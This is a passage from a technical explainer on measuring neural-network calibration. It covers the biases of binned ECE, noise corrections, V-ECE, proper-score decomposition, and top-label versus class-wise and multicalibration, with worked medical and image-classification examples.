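Suppose a network gives half its predictions a confidence of 0.62 and is right on 52% of them. It gives the other half 0.68 and is right on 78%. Every confidence is off by 0.10, so the true calibration error is 0.10. With bins of width 0.1, all the predictions fall in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.65. The binned ECE is therefore 0, and more test data won't correct it. Guo and colleagues' 15 bins have an edge at 0.667, which would separate these two groups, but groups at 0.61 and 0.66 would still share a bin, and their errors could cancel in the same way.

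Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning can understate calibration error but never overstate it. They also show that for any set of bins, and any model whose probabilities run continuously from 0 to 1, some pattern of outcomes makes the binned error 0 and the true error at least 0.49. In that pattern, the model's probabilities are far too low for half of each bin and far too high for the other half.

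Better estimators can't remove the problem entirely. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state a hardness result for yes/no predictions and the average squared gap. If the model's probabilities cover a range around 0.5, then for any estimator and any test set size, some patterns of outcomes make the estimate off by about 0.125 on average. This is because accuracy might swing up and down between confidences too close together for any test set to resolve. Real networks probably don't behave like this, but every estimate of calibration error relies on some assumption that they don't.

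Milder cancellation seems to occur in practice. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 64.3% accuracy, and measured its root-mean-square gap on 25,000 held-out images. The gap was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Finer bins also increase chance error, so such a rise points to hidden gaps only if the estimate corrects for chance.

### Gaps that arise by chance

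Take a perfectly calibrated network and a bin containing k predictions, all with confidence p. Each is right with probability p, independently of the others. A single right-or-wrong outcome has variance p(1 − p), and averaging k of them divides the variance by k, so the bin's accuracy has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/k). For large k the accuracy is approximately normal. The average distance of a normal variable from its mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected gap is therefore

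√(2/π) × √(p(1 − p)/k) = √(2p(1 − p)/(πk)).

Even when a model is perfectly calibrated, sampling noise produces a gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin. At a confidence of 0.7, the expected absolute gap is 0.014 for a bin of 667 predictions, the size of each bin when a test set of 10,000 is divided into 15 equal bins. If a researcher splits such a bin among 100 predicted classes, each class has about 7 predictions, and the expected gap rises to 0.14.

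The approximation is accurate even in small bins if mistakes are not rare. For 7 predictions at 0.7, an exact calculation gives 0.136. The approximation fails when the expected number of mistakes, k(1 − p), is well below one. With 7 predictions at 0.99, the formula gives 0.030 but the exact figure is 0.019, because such a bin usually contains no mistakes and its gap is then only 0.01. The formula also assumes that predictions are independent. If the test images are frames from a few videos, the network tends to get whole runs of them right or wrong, which makes chance gaps larger.

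These gaps add up because ECE takes their absolute values. A calibrated network with error rate e, tested on n inputs with M bins, has an expected ECE of at most about √(2M × e(1 − e)/(πn)). It reaches this ceiling when the bins contribute equally to the noise. Guo and colleagues' Reuters network had an error rate of 2.97% on 2,189 test articles, so chance alone could produce an expected ECE of up to 1.1%, and the measured 0.85% is not evidence of miscalibration. For their ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, the ceiling is 1.4%, so chance cannot account for the measured 16.53%.

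Sampling noise biases the measured gap less in a bin with a large true gap, because it lowers the measurement about as often as it raises it. The upward bias is therefore worst for well-calibrated models, which makes it harder to use ECE to check whether recalibration has worked.

### Choosing bins and correcting for chance

For several years researchers tried to fix ECE by choosing better bins. According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020), Nixon and colleagues found in 2019 that ECE depended on the number of bins, how they were formed and how the gaps were averaged. Equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions, gave more consistent rankings of recalibration methods than the usual equal-width bins.

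Roelofs and colleagues then measured the bias. They took the outputs of ten image classifiers and fitted one smooth curve to the distribution of each network's confidences and another to its accuracy at each confidence. They treated these curves as the truth, so they could calculate the true calibration error, generate artificial test sets, and see how far each estimator was from the true error on average. In one simulation, they gave a perfectly calibrated network the confidences of a CIFAR-10 ResNet. Across a million test sets of 200 predictions each, the standard 15-bin ECE was consistently large, although the true error was zero.

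Equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width bins on all three datasets. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 give most images a confidence close to 1, so equal-width bins put most predictions in the top bin and only a few in each of the others. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the size of the test set, so Roelofs and colleagues' estimator keeps adding equal-mass bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It had the lowest bias in the realistic simulations, but those simulations used fitted curves in which accuracy always rises with confidence, so they favour an estimator that assumes this.

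They also asked how much data it takes to detect miscalibration with a 5% false alarm rate. Detecting an error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points.

Squared gaps have a neater correction. If a bin has true accuracy a, the measured squared gap is on average the true squared gap plus a(1 − a)/k. In 2012 meteorologists proposed estimating that extra term as â(1 − â)/(k − 1), where â is the observed accuracy, and subtracting it. Kumar and colleagues proved that with this correction, the number of test predictions needed grows in proportion to the square root of the number of bins, rather than the number itself. A hundred times as many bins then needs roughly ten times as much data.

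ECE uses absolute gaps, which have no exact correction of this kind. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a model that assigns every case a probability of 0.5. If the event happens with frequency θ, the model's calibration error is |θ − 0.5|. The expected value of any estimator based on n outcomes is a polynomial in θ, but |θ − 0.5| is not a polynomial because it has a corner at θ = 0.5. Every estimator is therefore biased for some θ, and a designer can choose only the direction of the bias.

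### Smooth ECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth ECE (2023) replaces bins with a moving average. As Berta and colleagues describe it, the method takes each prediction's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus its confidence, and spreads this residual over nearby confidences with a bell curve. It then adds the curves together, and the score is the total absolute area under the sum, divided by the number of predictions. Wider bell curves give lower scores, so the method uses the width that equals the resulting score.

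Smooth ECE removes the jumps that occur when a prediction crosses the edge of a bin, but neighbouring residuals of opposite sign still partly cancel. For the network with confidences of 0.62 and 0.68, smooth ECE is about 0.047 with unlimited data. This is closer to the true error of 0.10 than the binned score of 0 is, but it is still less than half the true error.

### V-ECE, step by step

V-ECE (V for "variational") is a downward-biased estimator. When it is used to measure confidence calibration, q is the confidence, and Y is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong.

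1. Divide the test predictions at random into five parts.
2. Set one part aside and fit a recalibrator on the other four. This is a model that takes q and estimates how often such predictions are right.
3. For each prediction in the part set aside, compare the recalibrator's estimate with q. If the estimate is higher, record Y − q. If it is lower, record q − Y. If they are equal, record 0.
4. Repeat until every part has had its turn, average all the recorded numbers, and replace a negative result with 0.

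The predictions with a confidence of 0.62 have an accuracy of 52%. If the recalibrator estimates their accuracy at anything below 0.62, each correct prediction contributes 0.62 − 1 = −0.38 and each wrong one contributes 0.62. The average is 0.52 × (−0.38) + 0.48 × 0.62 = 0.10, which is the true gap between confidence and accuracy. An estimate of 0.61 would give the same result as 0.52, because it matters only whether the estimate is above or below 0.62. If the estimate were above 0.62, the average would be −0.10.

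The recalibrator is fitted without the outcomes being scored, so the signs it gives can't depend on the noise in them. A poor recalibrator can therefore only lower the expected score, and the average in step 4, before negative results are replaced with 0, is in expectation a lower bound on the true error. A single estimate can still be too high by chance, and replacing negative results with 0 can push the expected estimate above the true error by at most about the size of the sampling error. Binned ECE is the same average, but it takes the sign for each bin from the outcomes in that bin, so noise biases the score upward.

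The recorded numbers also show the direction of the error, which ECE does not. A number measures overconfidence when the recalibrator's estimate is below the confidence, and underconfidence otherwise. In the example, overconfidence and underconfidence each contribute 0.05 to the total of 0.10.

Berta and colleagues' default recalibrator starts with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, then uses decision trees to correct the remaining miscalibration. To test V-ECE, they needed classifiers with a known calibration error, so they built them from 344 real classifiers trained on tabular data. For each one, they trained a separate model to estimate how often each outcome followed each prediction. They then treated those estimates as the true probabilities and drew new outcomes from them.

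On problems with 3 to 26 classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators, but three of the other four were V-ECE with different recalibrators. The fourth, which uses kernel smoothing, overestimated the error almost every time. V-ECE overestimated it on at most 10% of the simulated datasets, but its estimates were typically only about 70% of the true error.

Those results concern errors in the whole probability vector. Confidence calibration is a yes/no problem, so the two-class results are more relevant to it, and V-ECE's advantage was smaller in those. V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true absolute error. A version with a simple three-parameter recalibrator did slightly better, and the ordinary 15-bin ECE with equal-mass bins was about as accurate as the default V-ECE, although it usually erred upwards. Smooth ECE and several other estimators that tend to overstate the error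 ranked eight models better than V-ECE did, because an overestimate that all the models share doesn't change their ranking. None of the classifiers were image networks, so it is unclear how well these results apply to the networks Guo and colleagues studied.

Chatterjee and Barber offer a simpler lower bound for the squared error that needs no recalibrator or tuning. They sort the predictions by probability, multiply each residual by its neighbour's, and average the products. Neighbours have nearly the same probability but independent outcomes, so chance errors average out and the square of their shared gap remains. For the ten predictions at the start, the result is −0.09, which gives no sign of miscalibration. The same data produced an ECE of 0.378 with one bin per prediction.

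### A perfect score for a constant confidence

Even if ECE could be measured exactly, a low value would not show that the confidences are useful. Suppose a network is right on 70% of its inputs, and an engineer replaces every confidence with 0.70. The true ECE is then zero, because 70% of the predictions made with confidence 0.70 are correct. Accuracy is unchanged because the network still picks the same classes. Like the earlier forecast of 0.3 every day, though, a constant confidence is little help with decisions. A hospital that sends a doctor every diagnosis with confidence below 0.9 would send all of them.

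Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried this on a Vision Transformer trained for ImageNet. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 images, used that accuracy as the confidence for every prediction on another 40,000, and split the remaining probability equally among the other 999 classes.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
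|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Constant confidence | 85.14% | 0.18% | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The constant confidence is the best of the three by accuracy and ECE alone, but the worst by both proper scoring rules. The log loss somewhat overstates how much worse it is, because about 1.31 of the 1.45 comes from the network's mistakes, where the true class received only 1/999 of the leftover probability. Dividing that probability less crudely would have lowered the log loss.

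### Splitting a proper score in two

Proper scores catch the constant confidence because they measure refinement as well as calibration, and a little algebra separates the two. Take all predictions with confidence p and let a be their accuracy. The squared difference between confidence and outcome is (1 − p)² for a correct prediction and p² for a wrong one, so its average is

a(1 − p)² + (1 − a)p² = (p − a)² + a(1 − a).

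The first term on the right is the squared calibration gap. The second depends only on how the predictions are grouped, and it is small when each group's accuracy, a, is close to 0 or 1. Averaging both terms over all confidences splits the score into a calibration term and a refinement term. If the overall accuracy is A, the refinement term equals A(1 − A) minus the variance of a across the groups. A constant confidence puts every prediction in one group, so the variance is zero and the refinement term is at its maximum, A(1 − A).

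Here are three invented networks, each right on 70% of inputs. The second and third each divide their predictions into two equal groups.

| Confidences | Accuracies | ECE | Calibration term | Refinement term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| 0.95 and 0.60 | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.006 | 0.170 | 0.176 |

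The constant network has a better ECE than the overconfident network in the bottom row, but a worse total score. The overconfident network is also easy to repair, since changing 0.95 to 0.90 and 0.60 to 0.50 turns it into the middle network. The constant network gives every prediction the same confidence, so changing that value cannot recover the distinctions it has lost.

Every proper score splits in this way into a calibration term and a refinement term. In the earlier example, a model gave 0.7 to cases of which 60% were positive, and correcting the probability to 0.6 cut the log loss from 0.696 to 0.673. The calibration term is the difference, 0.023, and the refinement term is the remaining 0.673. The calibration term is the most that relabelling the probabilities could reduce the loss, and V-ECE estimates that reduction for a loss tailored to absolute gaps.

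In Guo et al.'s CIFAR-100 results, LeNet-5 had a much lower ECE than ResNet-110 but a higher log loss (1.66 against 1.50), so the ResNet assigned better probabilities overall.

### Chidambaram and Ge's reporting proposal

Chidambaram and Ge object to papers that report only accuracy and some form of ECE. They propose that researchers choose a proper score for the model's overall performance, then report that score, the calibration error derived from it, and accuracy. With the Brier score, they would report squared calibration gaps. The usual ECE can't be derived this way, because it uses absolute gaps, which are not the calibration term of any fixed proper score. Researchers can also use the total score to compare recalibration methods on the same network without any bins.

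The overall score has to cover the whole probability vector. The three-network example compared only the confidence with whether the prediction was right. That is safe when the networks make the same predictions, but it can be badly misleading when they don't. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes always picks a wrong class and gives it a probability barely above 0.001. The squared error of its confidence is about one in a million, because the confidence is near 0 and the predictions are always wrong. Its full Brier score is about 1, which is very poor.

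Chidambaram and Ge also extend the reliability diagram. They draw accuracy against confidence as a smooth curve, surrounded by a band whose width is the rest of the loss at each confidence, so a wide band indicates poor refinement. They replace the histogram of confidences with a second curve. For the Vision Transformer with a constant confidence, the accuracy curve lies on the diagonal at that confidence, but the band is so wide that the diagram needs a different vertical scale from the others.

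## The missing condition: which class was predicted

Confidence calibration groups predictions by confidence alone, so overconfidence about one class can cancel underconfidence about another. Even an exact value of ECE would miss these errors, and narrower bins don't help because both errors can occur at the same confidence. Gupta and Ramdas argue that this makes confidence calibration hard to use for decisions, and they propose a stricter condition that also accounts for the predicted class.

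### What a patient can infer

Gupta and Ramdas imagine a patient who learns from a classifier that she most likely has disease D, with probability 0.6, and that this number is confidence calibrated. She can infer that, of all the patients who received a probability of 0.6 for any disease, 60% had the disease the classifier named. But she wants to know what fraction of the patients who received a probability of 0.6 for disease D had disease D, and confidence calibration doesn't determine that fraction.

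The argument comes down to three claims.

1. The user of a classifier learns two things, the predicted class and the confidence.
2. A guarantee about the prediction should apply to the cases in which the user would have learned the same two things.
3. Confidence calibration applies to all cases with the same confidence, including those with a different predicted class.

If all three claims are true, confidence calibration is not the guarantee the user needs. The third is true by definition, and the first describes most classifiers in use. The second, about which cases a guarantee should apply to, needs an argument. Gupta and Ramdas argue that the class and the confidence are what the recipient knows, and they see "no apparent justification" for using one and ignoring the other. The farmer who needed rain forecasts only in summer had a similar complaint, but the predicted class is part of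 the classifier's output, while the season was not part of the meteorologist's forecast.

In their other medical example, a model that is usually right grades tumours. It gives one patient a 95% probability of grade III, 3% of grade II and 2% of grade I, and her doctors recommend an invasive treatment. The hospital wants assurance that only 5% of the patients who get this recommendation have a lower grade. Confidence calibration guarantees a 5% error rate only across all predictions made with 95% confidence, whatever the grade. The error rate could be higher among the grade III predictions if it were lower among the others.

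### Two patients, one confidence

Gupta and Ramdas show how bad this can get with a simple example. Two kinds of patient are equally common, and the classifier gives its predictions for both a confidence of 0.6.

| Patient | Predicted disease | Confidence | Chance that the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | disease 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| b | disease 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Every prediction has a confidence of 0.6, and the pooled accuracy is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6, so the classifier is perfectly confidence calibrated, with an ECE of 0. But 0.6 is the wrong confidence for both predicted classes. Only 20% of the patients predicted to have disease 1 have it, while all of the patients predicted to have disease 2 do. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.4 for each class, so the average gap is also 0.4.

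Suppose each disease has a treatment worth giving when the probability of the disease is above 0.5. A doctor who trusts the confidence of 0.6 will treat everybody. That is right for patients of kind b, but four out of five patients of kind a will be treated for a disease they don't have. More test data would not reveal the problem to anyone who looked only at confidence and accuracy.

The example proves that such a classifier is possible, but how often real networks behave this way has to be measured.

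### Top-label calibration and TL-ECE

The repair is to add the predicted class to the condition. A network is top-label calibrated if

P(Y = Ŷ | Ŷ = c, P̂ = p) = p, for every class c and every confidence p.

Among the photographs that the network labels "dog" with confidence 0.8, 80% must show dogs, and the same must hold separately for "wolf" and "fox". The matching error score, TL-ECE, averages the gap over all predictions after splitting them by class as well as confidence:

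TL-ECE = E[ |P(Y = Ŷ | Ŷ, P̂) − P̂| ].

For the two patients it is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

ECE can never exceed TL-ECE. To see why, take all the predictions with confidence p. Let w_c be the share of them that name class c, and let a_c be the accuracy of those. The pooled accuracy is the sum of w_c × a_c over the classes, and the shares add up to 1, so the pooled gap is

|Σ w_c a_c − p| = |Σ w_c (a_c − p)| ≤ Σ w_c |a_c − p|.

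The inequality holds because positive and negative terms can cancel on the left but not on the right. Averaging both sides over all confidences gives ECE ≤ TL-ECE, so a top-label calibrated network is also confidence calibrated.

The two scores are equal when, at each confidence level, the model is either overconfident for every predicted class or underconfident for every predicted class. This was nearly true of a random forest that Gupta and Ramdas trained to recognise seven types of forest cover, so pooling the classes hid little of its calibration error.

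Pooling also hides less miscalibration at high confidence. Suppose the pooled accuracy at confidence p is exactly p. The average gap by class is largest when the network is always right when it predicts some classes and always wrong when it predicts the others. A share p of the predictions then has a gap of 1 − p, and the remaining 1 − p has a gap of p, so the average gap is 2p(1 − p). At a confidence of 0.6 this maximum is 0.48, not far above the 0.4 in the example. It falls to 0.18 at 0.9 and to 0.02 at 0.99.

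But a small average gap can include a very large gap for a rare class. A network might make 1,000 diagnoses at a confidence of 0.95, of which 20 name a rare cancer. If all 20 are wrong, and so are 30 of the other 980, the pooled accuracy is still exactly 95%. TL-ECE is only 0.038, because it weights each class by how often the network predicts it. Anyone worried about the rare cancer would have to look at that class's own gap. The random forest in the forest-cover data was also much worse calibrated on the three rarest types than on the common ones.

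### With two classes

Gupta and Ramdas assume at least three classes, but the difference between the two conditions is easiest to see with two classes. Suppose a test for a disease gives half its patients a positive result and the other half a negative result, always with confidence 0.8. The positive results are right 70% of the time and the negative ones 90% of the time. Overall, 80% are right, so the test is confidence calibrated, but its TL-ECE is 0.10.

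We can also describe the same test by q, the probability it assigns to having the disease. A positive result with confidence 0.8 means q = 0.8, and 70% of those patients have the disease. A negative result with confidence 0.8 means q = 0.2, and 10% of those patients have it. The test fails the ordinary condition for a yes/no forecast, P(Y = 1 | forecast = q) = q, at both values of q.

For any two-class classifier, the predicted class and the confidence together give the same information as q, the predicted probability of disease. If q is above 0.5, the prediction is "positive" with confidence q, and if q is below 0.5, it is "negative" with confidence 1 − q. A negative prediction with confidence 1 − q is right with frequency 1 − q exactly when the disease occurs with frequency q. Top-label calibration with two classes is therefore the same calibration that meteorologists have long checked.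 Confidence calibration is weaker because it pools forecasts of q with forecasts of 1 − q, which have the same confidence.

The fold hides a common kind of mistake. In the example, the test puts the probability of disease 10 points too high for every patient. This makes it overconfident in positive results and underconfident in negative ones, so the two errors cancel. A model trained in a hospital where a disease is common could easily produce this pattern when used in a hospital where the disease is rare.

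The error can also change a decision. If a needless treatment does three times as much harm as a missed one, treatment is worthwhile only if the probability of illness is above 0.75. A doctor who trusts the confidence of 0.8 will treat the patients with positive results, although only 70% of them are ill.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) plotted the probability of the positive class in their diagrams for yes/no problems, so their networks passed the stronger test. A confidence diagram for the same networks could have looked good even if the probabilities had been biased towards one answer.

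### Predicted class and true class

Some researchers split their cases by true class instead. This does not test calibration, although the two splits sound similar. The user knows the predicted class at the time of the prediction, but the true class is the outcome being predicted. Splitting by true class is like judging a weather forecaster separately on the days that turned out wet, which the forecaster could not have identified in advance.

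A forecaster who gives a 0.3 chance of rain on 100 days, of which 30 are wet, is perfectly calibrated. On the wet days alone, her average forecast is 0.3 and the frequency of rain is 1, an apparent gap of 0.7. On the dry days, the apparent gap is 0.3. Only a forecaster who was always certain and always right would have no gap in either group.

The mistake is easy to make in medicine, where researchers want to know how a model does on the people who have a disease. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records, chest X-rays or both. They found that ECE was low for most conditions but that the error for patients who had the condition was very large, and they concluded that the models had "severe class-dependent miscalibration". Their formula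 conditions on the predicted class, but they computed the error over patients whose true label is that class.

Here are their results for the four rarest conditions with the model that used health records alone. The shares come from the training set.

| Condition | Share of patients who have it | ECE | Error among patients who have it | Error among patients who don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other upper respiratory disease | 6.29% | 0.98% | 91.94% | 6.23% |
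| Gastrointestinal haemorrhage | 7.08% | 0.58% | 91.64% | 6.89% |
| Acute cerebrovascular disease | 7.99% | 1.08% | 47.76% | 4.68% |
| Heart attack | 8.57% | 0.73% | 88.27% | 8.22% |

A model that can't tell patients apart and gives each of them a 7.08% chance of haemorrhage can be perfectly calibrated. Grouped by true class, its errors would be 92.92% among patients who have a haemorrhage and 7.08% among those who don't, almost the same as the figures in the table. A well-calibrated model that could tell patients apart slightly would have slightly smaller errors in both groups, as this one did. The model was much better at recognising acute cerebrovascular disease, such as stroke, and its errors there were smaller. For rare conditions, the large errors that Lechuga López and colleagues report are therefore consistent with good calibration when patients are grouped by outcome. They show that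 the model can barely identify who has a haemorrhage, which is a failure of refinement, but they aren't evidence for or against top-label calibration.

### A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10

Gupta and Ramdas looked for cancellation in a real network, a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They sorted its 10,000 test predictions into ten bins of width 0.1 and then split each bin by predicted class.

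In the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the average confidence was 0.545 and the overall accuracy was almost the same, so the bin's point on an ordinary reliability diagram lies nearly on the diagonal. But when the network predicted one particular class in this bin, it was right only about 20% of the time, and when it predicted another, it was right about 90% of the time. This is close to the two-patient example. (An appendix to the paper puts the gap for the less accurate class at about 0.15, although an accuracy of 0.2 implies about 0.35, so the exact size is in doubt.)

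These gaps are suggestive but not conclusive, because they probably rest on few photographs and Gupta and Ramdas picked out the two extreme classes after seeing the results. Nearly 92% of the predictions fell in the top bin, which leaves about 800 for all the others. If those were spread evenly over the five bins from 0.4 to 0.9, the bin from 0.5 to 0.6 would hold 160 predictions, or 16 for each predicted class. Even if the network were perfectly calibrated for every class, at least one of the ten classes would then show an accuracy of 0.2 or lower in that bin in about 4% of test sets. With only 10 predictions per class, this would happen in about 26%.

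The top bin provides less striking but much stronger evidence. The pooled gap there was about 0.01, but for one predicted class, which made up roughly 8% of all test predictions, it was about 0.05. With some 800 predictions, chance would typically move the accuracy by 0.01 or less, so this gap is almost certainly real. It also matters more in practice. If the network was overconfident about that class, it made about 40 more mistakes than its confidence implied, compared with five or six for a gap of 0.35 on 16 predictions.

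Gupta and Ramdas then compared the two scores for four network designs, using every number of bins from 5 to 25. TL-ECE was often two to three times as large as ECE.

That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. TL-ECE computed on a test set can't be lower than ECE computed with the same bins, because splitting a bin never lowers the total. The gap expected by chance in a group of predictions is also inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size. If every bin is split evenly among ten classes, the chance part of the score grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, so a perfectly top-label calibrated network would be expected to have a TL-ECE about three times its ECE from noise alone.

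The size of TL-ECE is more informative than the ratio. With 15 bins, the four networks scored between 0.023 and 0.029 on CIFAR-10. If a perfectly calibrated network made 9,200 predictions at about 0.985, spread evenly over ten classes, and another 800 at about 0.7, spread over 80 combinations of class and bin, noise alone would give it an expected TL-ECE of about 0.012. The measured scores are roughly double that, so some of the miscalibration by class is probably real. Subtracting 0.012 wouldn't show how much, because noise adds little to a gap that is already large.

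Gupta and Ramdas also report the largest gap for any combination of class and bin, which ranged from 0.275 to 0.771 on CIFAR-10. A single combination with only one or two photographs can produce a gap that large.

### A hundred classes, seven images to a cell

Noise is a much bigger problem when there are more classes. With 15 bins, the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 make 1,500 cells, one for each pair of predicted class and bin, so the 10,000 test images average 6.7 per cell. By the earlier noise formula, chance alone produces a gap of about 0.14 in a cell that small at a confidence of 0.7.

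Most networks are very confident about most images, so the average number of predictions per cell is misleading. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network makes 6,000 predictions at about 0.98 confidence, 60 for each class, and spreads the other 4,000, at about 0.6, over 1,000 cells, four in each. The cells with 60 predictions add less than 0.01 to TL-ECE. The cells with four have gaps of about 0.2 between confidence and accuracy by chance, and add about 0.08. The expected total is about 0.09, even though the network's true TL-ECE is 0. If the same number of mistakes were spread evenly over all 1,500 cells, the expected total would be about 0.12.

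Gupta and Ramdas's four networks had TL-ECEs between 0.103 and 0.127 on CIFAR-100. Noise could account for most of this error, or even all of it as far as one can tell from these figures alone. So the figures don't show that the networks are four or five times as badly calibrated by class on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10.

ImageNet has too few test images to measure calibration separately for each predicted class. Le Coz and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, point out that a test set of 25,000 images contains only about 25 for each of the 1,000 predicted classes. Dividing those among 15 bins leaves fewer than two per bin on average, too few to estimate accuracy or average confidence.

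Simulating the noise can make TL-ECE useful even when cells are small. Each simulation keeps the class and confidence of every test prediction, replaces each outcome with a random draw that is "right" with probability equal to the confidence, and recomputes TL-ECE. Many repetitions give the range of scores that a perfectly top-label calibrated network would get on the same test set, and only a score above that range is evidence of miscalibration. Another option is to adapt Berta and colleagues' V-ECE by giving its recalibrator the predicted class along with the confidence. A recalibrator that learns nothing useful about the classes would then lower the estimate instead of inflating it.

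A cruder check drops the bins and compares average confidence with accuracy for each predicted class. With about 100 predictions per class on CIFAR-100, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.03 between the two. The check would miss a class whose calibration errors at high and low confidences cancel out, but it would find one on which the network is consistently overconfident.

### When every class leads to the same action

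The patient in Gupta and Ramdas's argument acts on the name of the disease, but some other users don't act on the predicted class. Le Coz and colleagues reduce calibration to one yes/no question, "Is the prediction correct?", whatever the class. They have in mind systems that reject uncertain predictions, detect inputs unlike the training data, or choose which examples people should label next. They write that stronger kinds of calibration are "both difficult and useless" for these purposes.

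The manager of the hospital that accepts only diagnoses with a confidence of at least 0.9 wants to know how many of them will be wrong, and confidence calibration is the right guarantee for that. If the network is confidence calibrated and 1,000 accepted diagnoses have an average confidence of 0.96, she should expect 40 mistakes. How the mistakes are divided among the diseases doesn't affect that total. Unlike the stricter guarantee, confidence calibration can also be checked with a modest amount of data even if there are thousands of diseases.

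This works only if all mistakes do the same amount of harm. In the example with 50 patients of each kind, if a wrong diagnosis of disease 1 does 10 units of harm and a wrong diagnosis of disease 2 does 1 unit, then at a confidence of 0.6 the manager expects 20 mistakes of each kind, or 220 units of harm. In fact, all 40 mistakes will be about disease 1, which makes 400 units. She predicted the total number of mistakes correctly, but the harm is nearly twice what she expected.

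Knowing the accuracy for each predicted disease can help even when all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose doctors have time to review 50 of the 100 patients. All the confidences are 0.6, so the hospital can only choose at random, and about 20 of the 50 diagnoses it accepts will be wrong. If it knew the accuracy for each predicted disease, it would send the doctors every patient with a diagnosis of disease 1 and make no mistakes on the rest. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, make the general point that if recalibration keeps predictions in the same order of confidence, it can't change which ones a system accepts at a given rate. Doing better requires a new order, and the predicted class is one of the easiest pieces of information to obtain for that purpose.

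Confidence calibration is enough to forecast the total number of mistakes, or their total harm if every mistake is equally harmful, but not to choose which predictions to trust. It is least adequate for a person who receives a single diagnosis.

### Why stop at the class?

Conditioning on the predicted class can still leave the probability wrong for each patient. A patient who knows her age and symptoms would like a probability conditioned on those too. Suppose a classifier tells everyone in a group "disease D, 0.6". Half are young and have the disease 20% of the time, and half are old and always have it. The classifier is top-label calibrated, with a TL-ECE of 0, because 60% of the group has the disease. But its probability is off by 0.4 for each patient, as in the original example.

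Perez-Lebel and colleagues studied this kind of variation in neural networks in 2023. Ignoring it raises the average squared error of the confidence. A confidence of 0.6 for everyone gives an average of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which falls to 0.08 if the young get 0.2 and the old get 1.0. The difference, 0.16, is the variance of the true rates within the group, and no calibration score based only on class and confidence can detect it.

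In *Clustered Calibration*, Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025) likewise criticize methods that recalibrate each class separately for overlooking subpopulations within a class. Their method groups inputs by the features the model has learned and adjusts the probabilities partly according to the group. On six tabular datasets, it matched or improved on the log loss and Brier score of strong methods that treat all inputs alike. Where it improved on them, the groups presumably differed in reliability in ways the original probabilities didn't reflect.

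A more ambitious answer is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. As Rabanser and Papernot describe it, a model's confidence must be calibrated not only overall but also within many subgroups of inputs. In the notation used here, for every group S in a chosen collection,

P(Y = Ŷ | P̂ = p, input in S) ≈ p, for every confidence p.

If the collection has one group for each predicted class, this is approximately top-label calibration. The groups can also overlap. For example, one patient can belong to "women", "over 60" and "diagnosed with disease D", and the confidence must be right on average in each of these groups.

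Overlapping groups make the condition more practical to check. Suppose a hospital records 20 yes/no facts about each of 10,000 patients. Sorting the patients by all 20 facts would create more than a million groups, nearly all of them empty. Sorting them by each pair of facts instead gives 760 overlapping groups. If the answers are evenly divided and unrelated, each group has about 2,500 patients, which is enough to check calibration. But Lavi and colleagues note that somebody has to choose the groups in advance, and the model may still be badly calibrated for a group that was left out.

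A second model can help find such groups. Rabanser and Papernot cite a 2025 result by Gollakota and colleagues that links multicalibration to predicting a model's own mistakes. If a second model, given the input, can predict which answers are correct more accurately than the first model's confidence does, then that confidence is wrong on some set of inputs. In the original two-patient example, the second model would need only the predicted disease.

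Gupta and Ramdas ask for calibration given the predicted class and the confidence, because the classifier reports both to every user. The same reasoning is an argument against requiring more conditions of every classifier, since a doctor may know the patient's age, a laboratory may know only the sample, and the developer can't foresee what each user will know. On this view, top-label calibration is a minimum for any classifier, and developers who know more about their users can add conditions.

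The reply is reasonable, but it makes the right condition depend on how much the classifier reports. The tumour model gave the patient probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%. If a guarantee should apply to everyone who received the same report, it should apply to the patients who received those three numbers, not to everyone with 95% for grade III. That guarantee is full calibration. Gupta and Ramdas consider it infeasible to achieve or verify with even four or five classes, so their reason for stopping at the predicted class is partly practical.

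## The probabilities of the other classes: class-wise, top-K and full calibration

Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, compare two reports on a tumour that could be grade 1, 2, 3 or 4. One gives the grades probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Both predict grade 1 with a confidence of 0.5, so confidence calibration and top-label calibration do not distinguish between them. But the chance of grade 3 or 4 is 0.2 in the first report and 0.4 in the second, and that difference might justify a more aggressive therapy. Neither condition requires the probabilities of the other grades to be right.

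### Definitions

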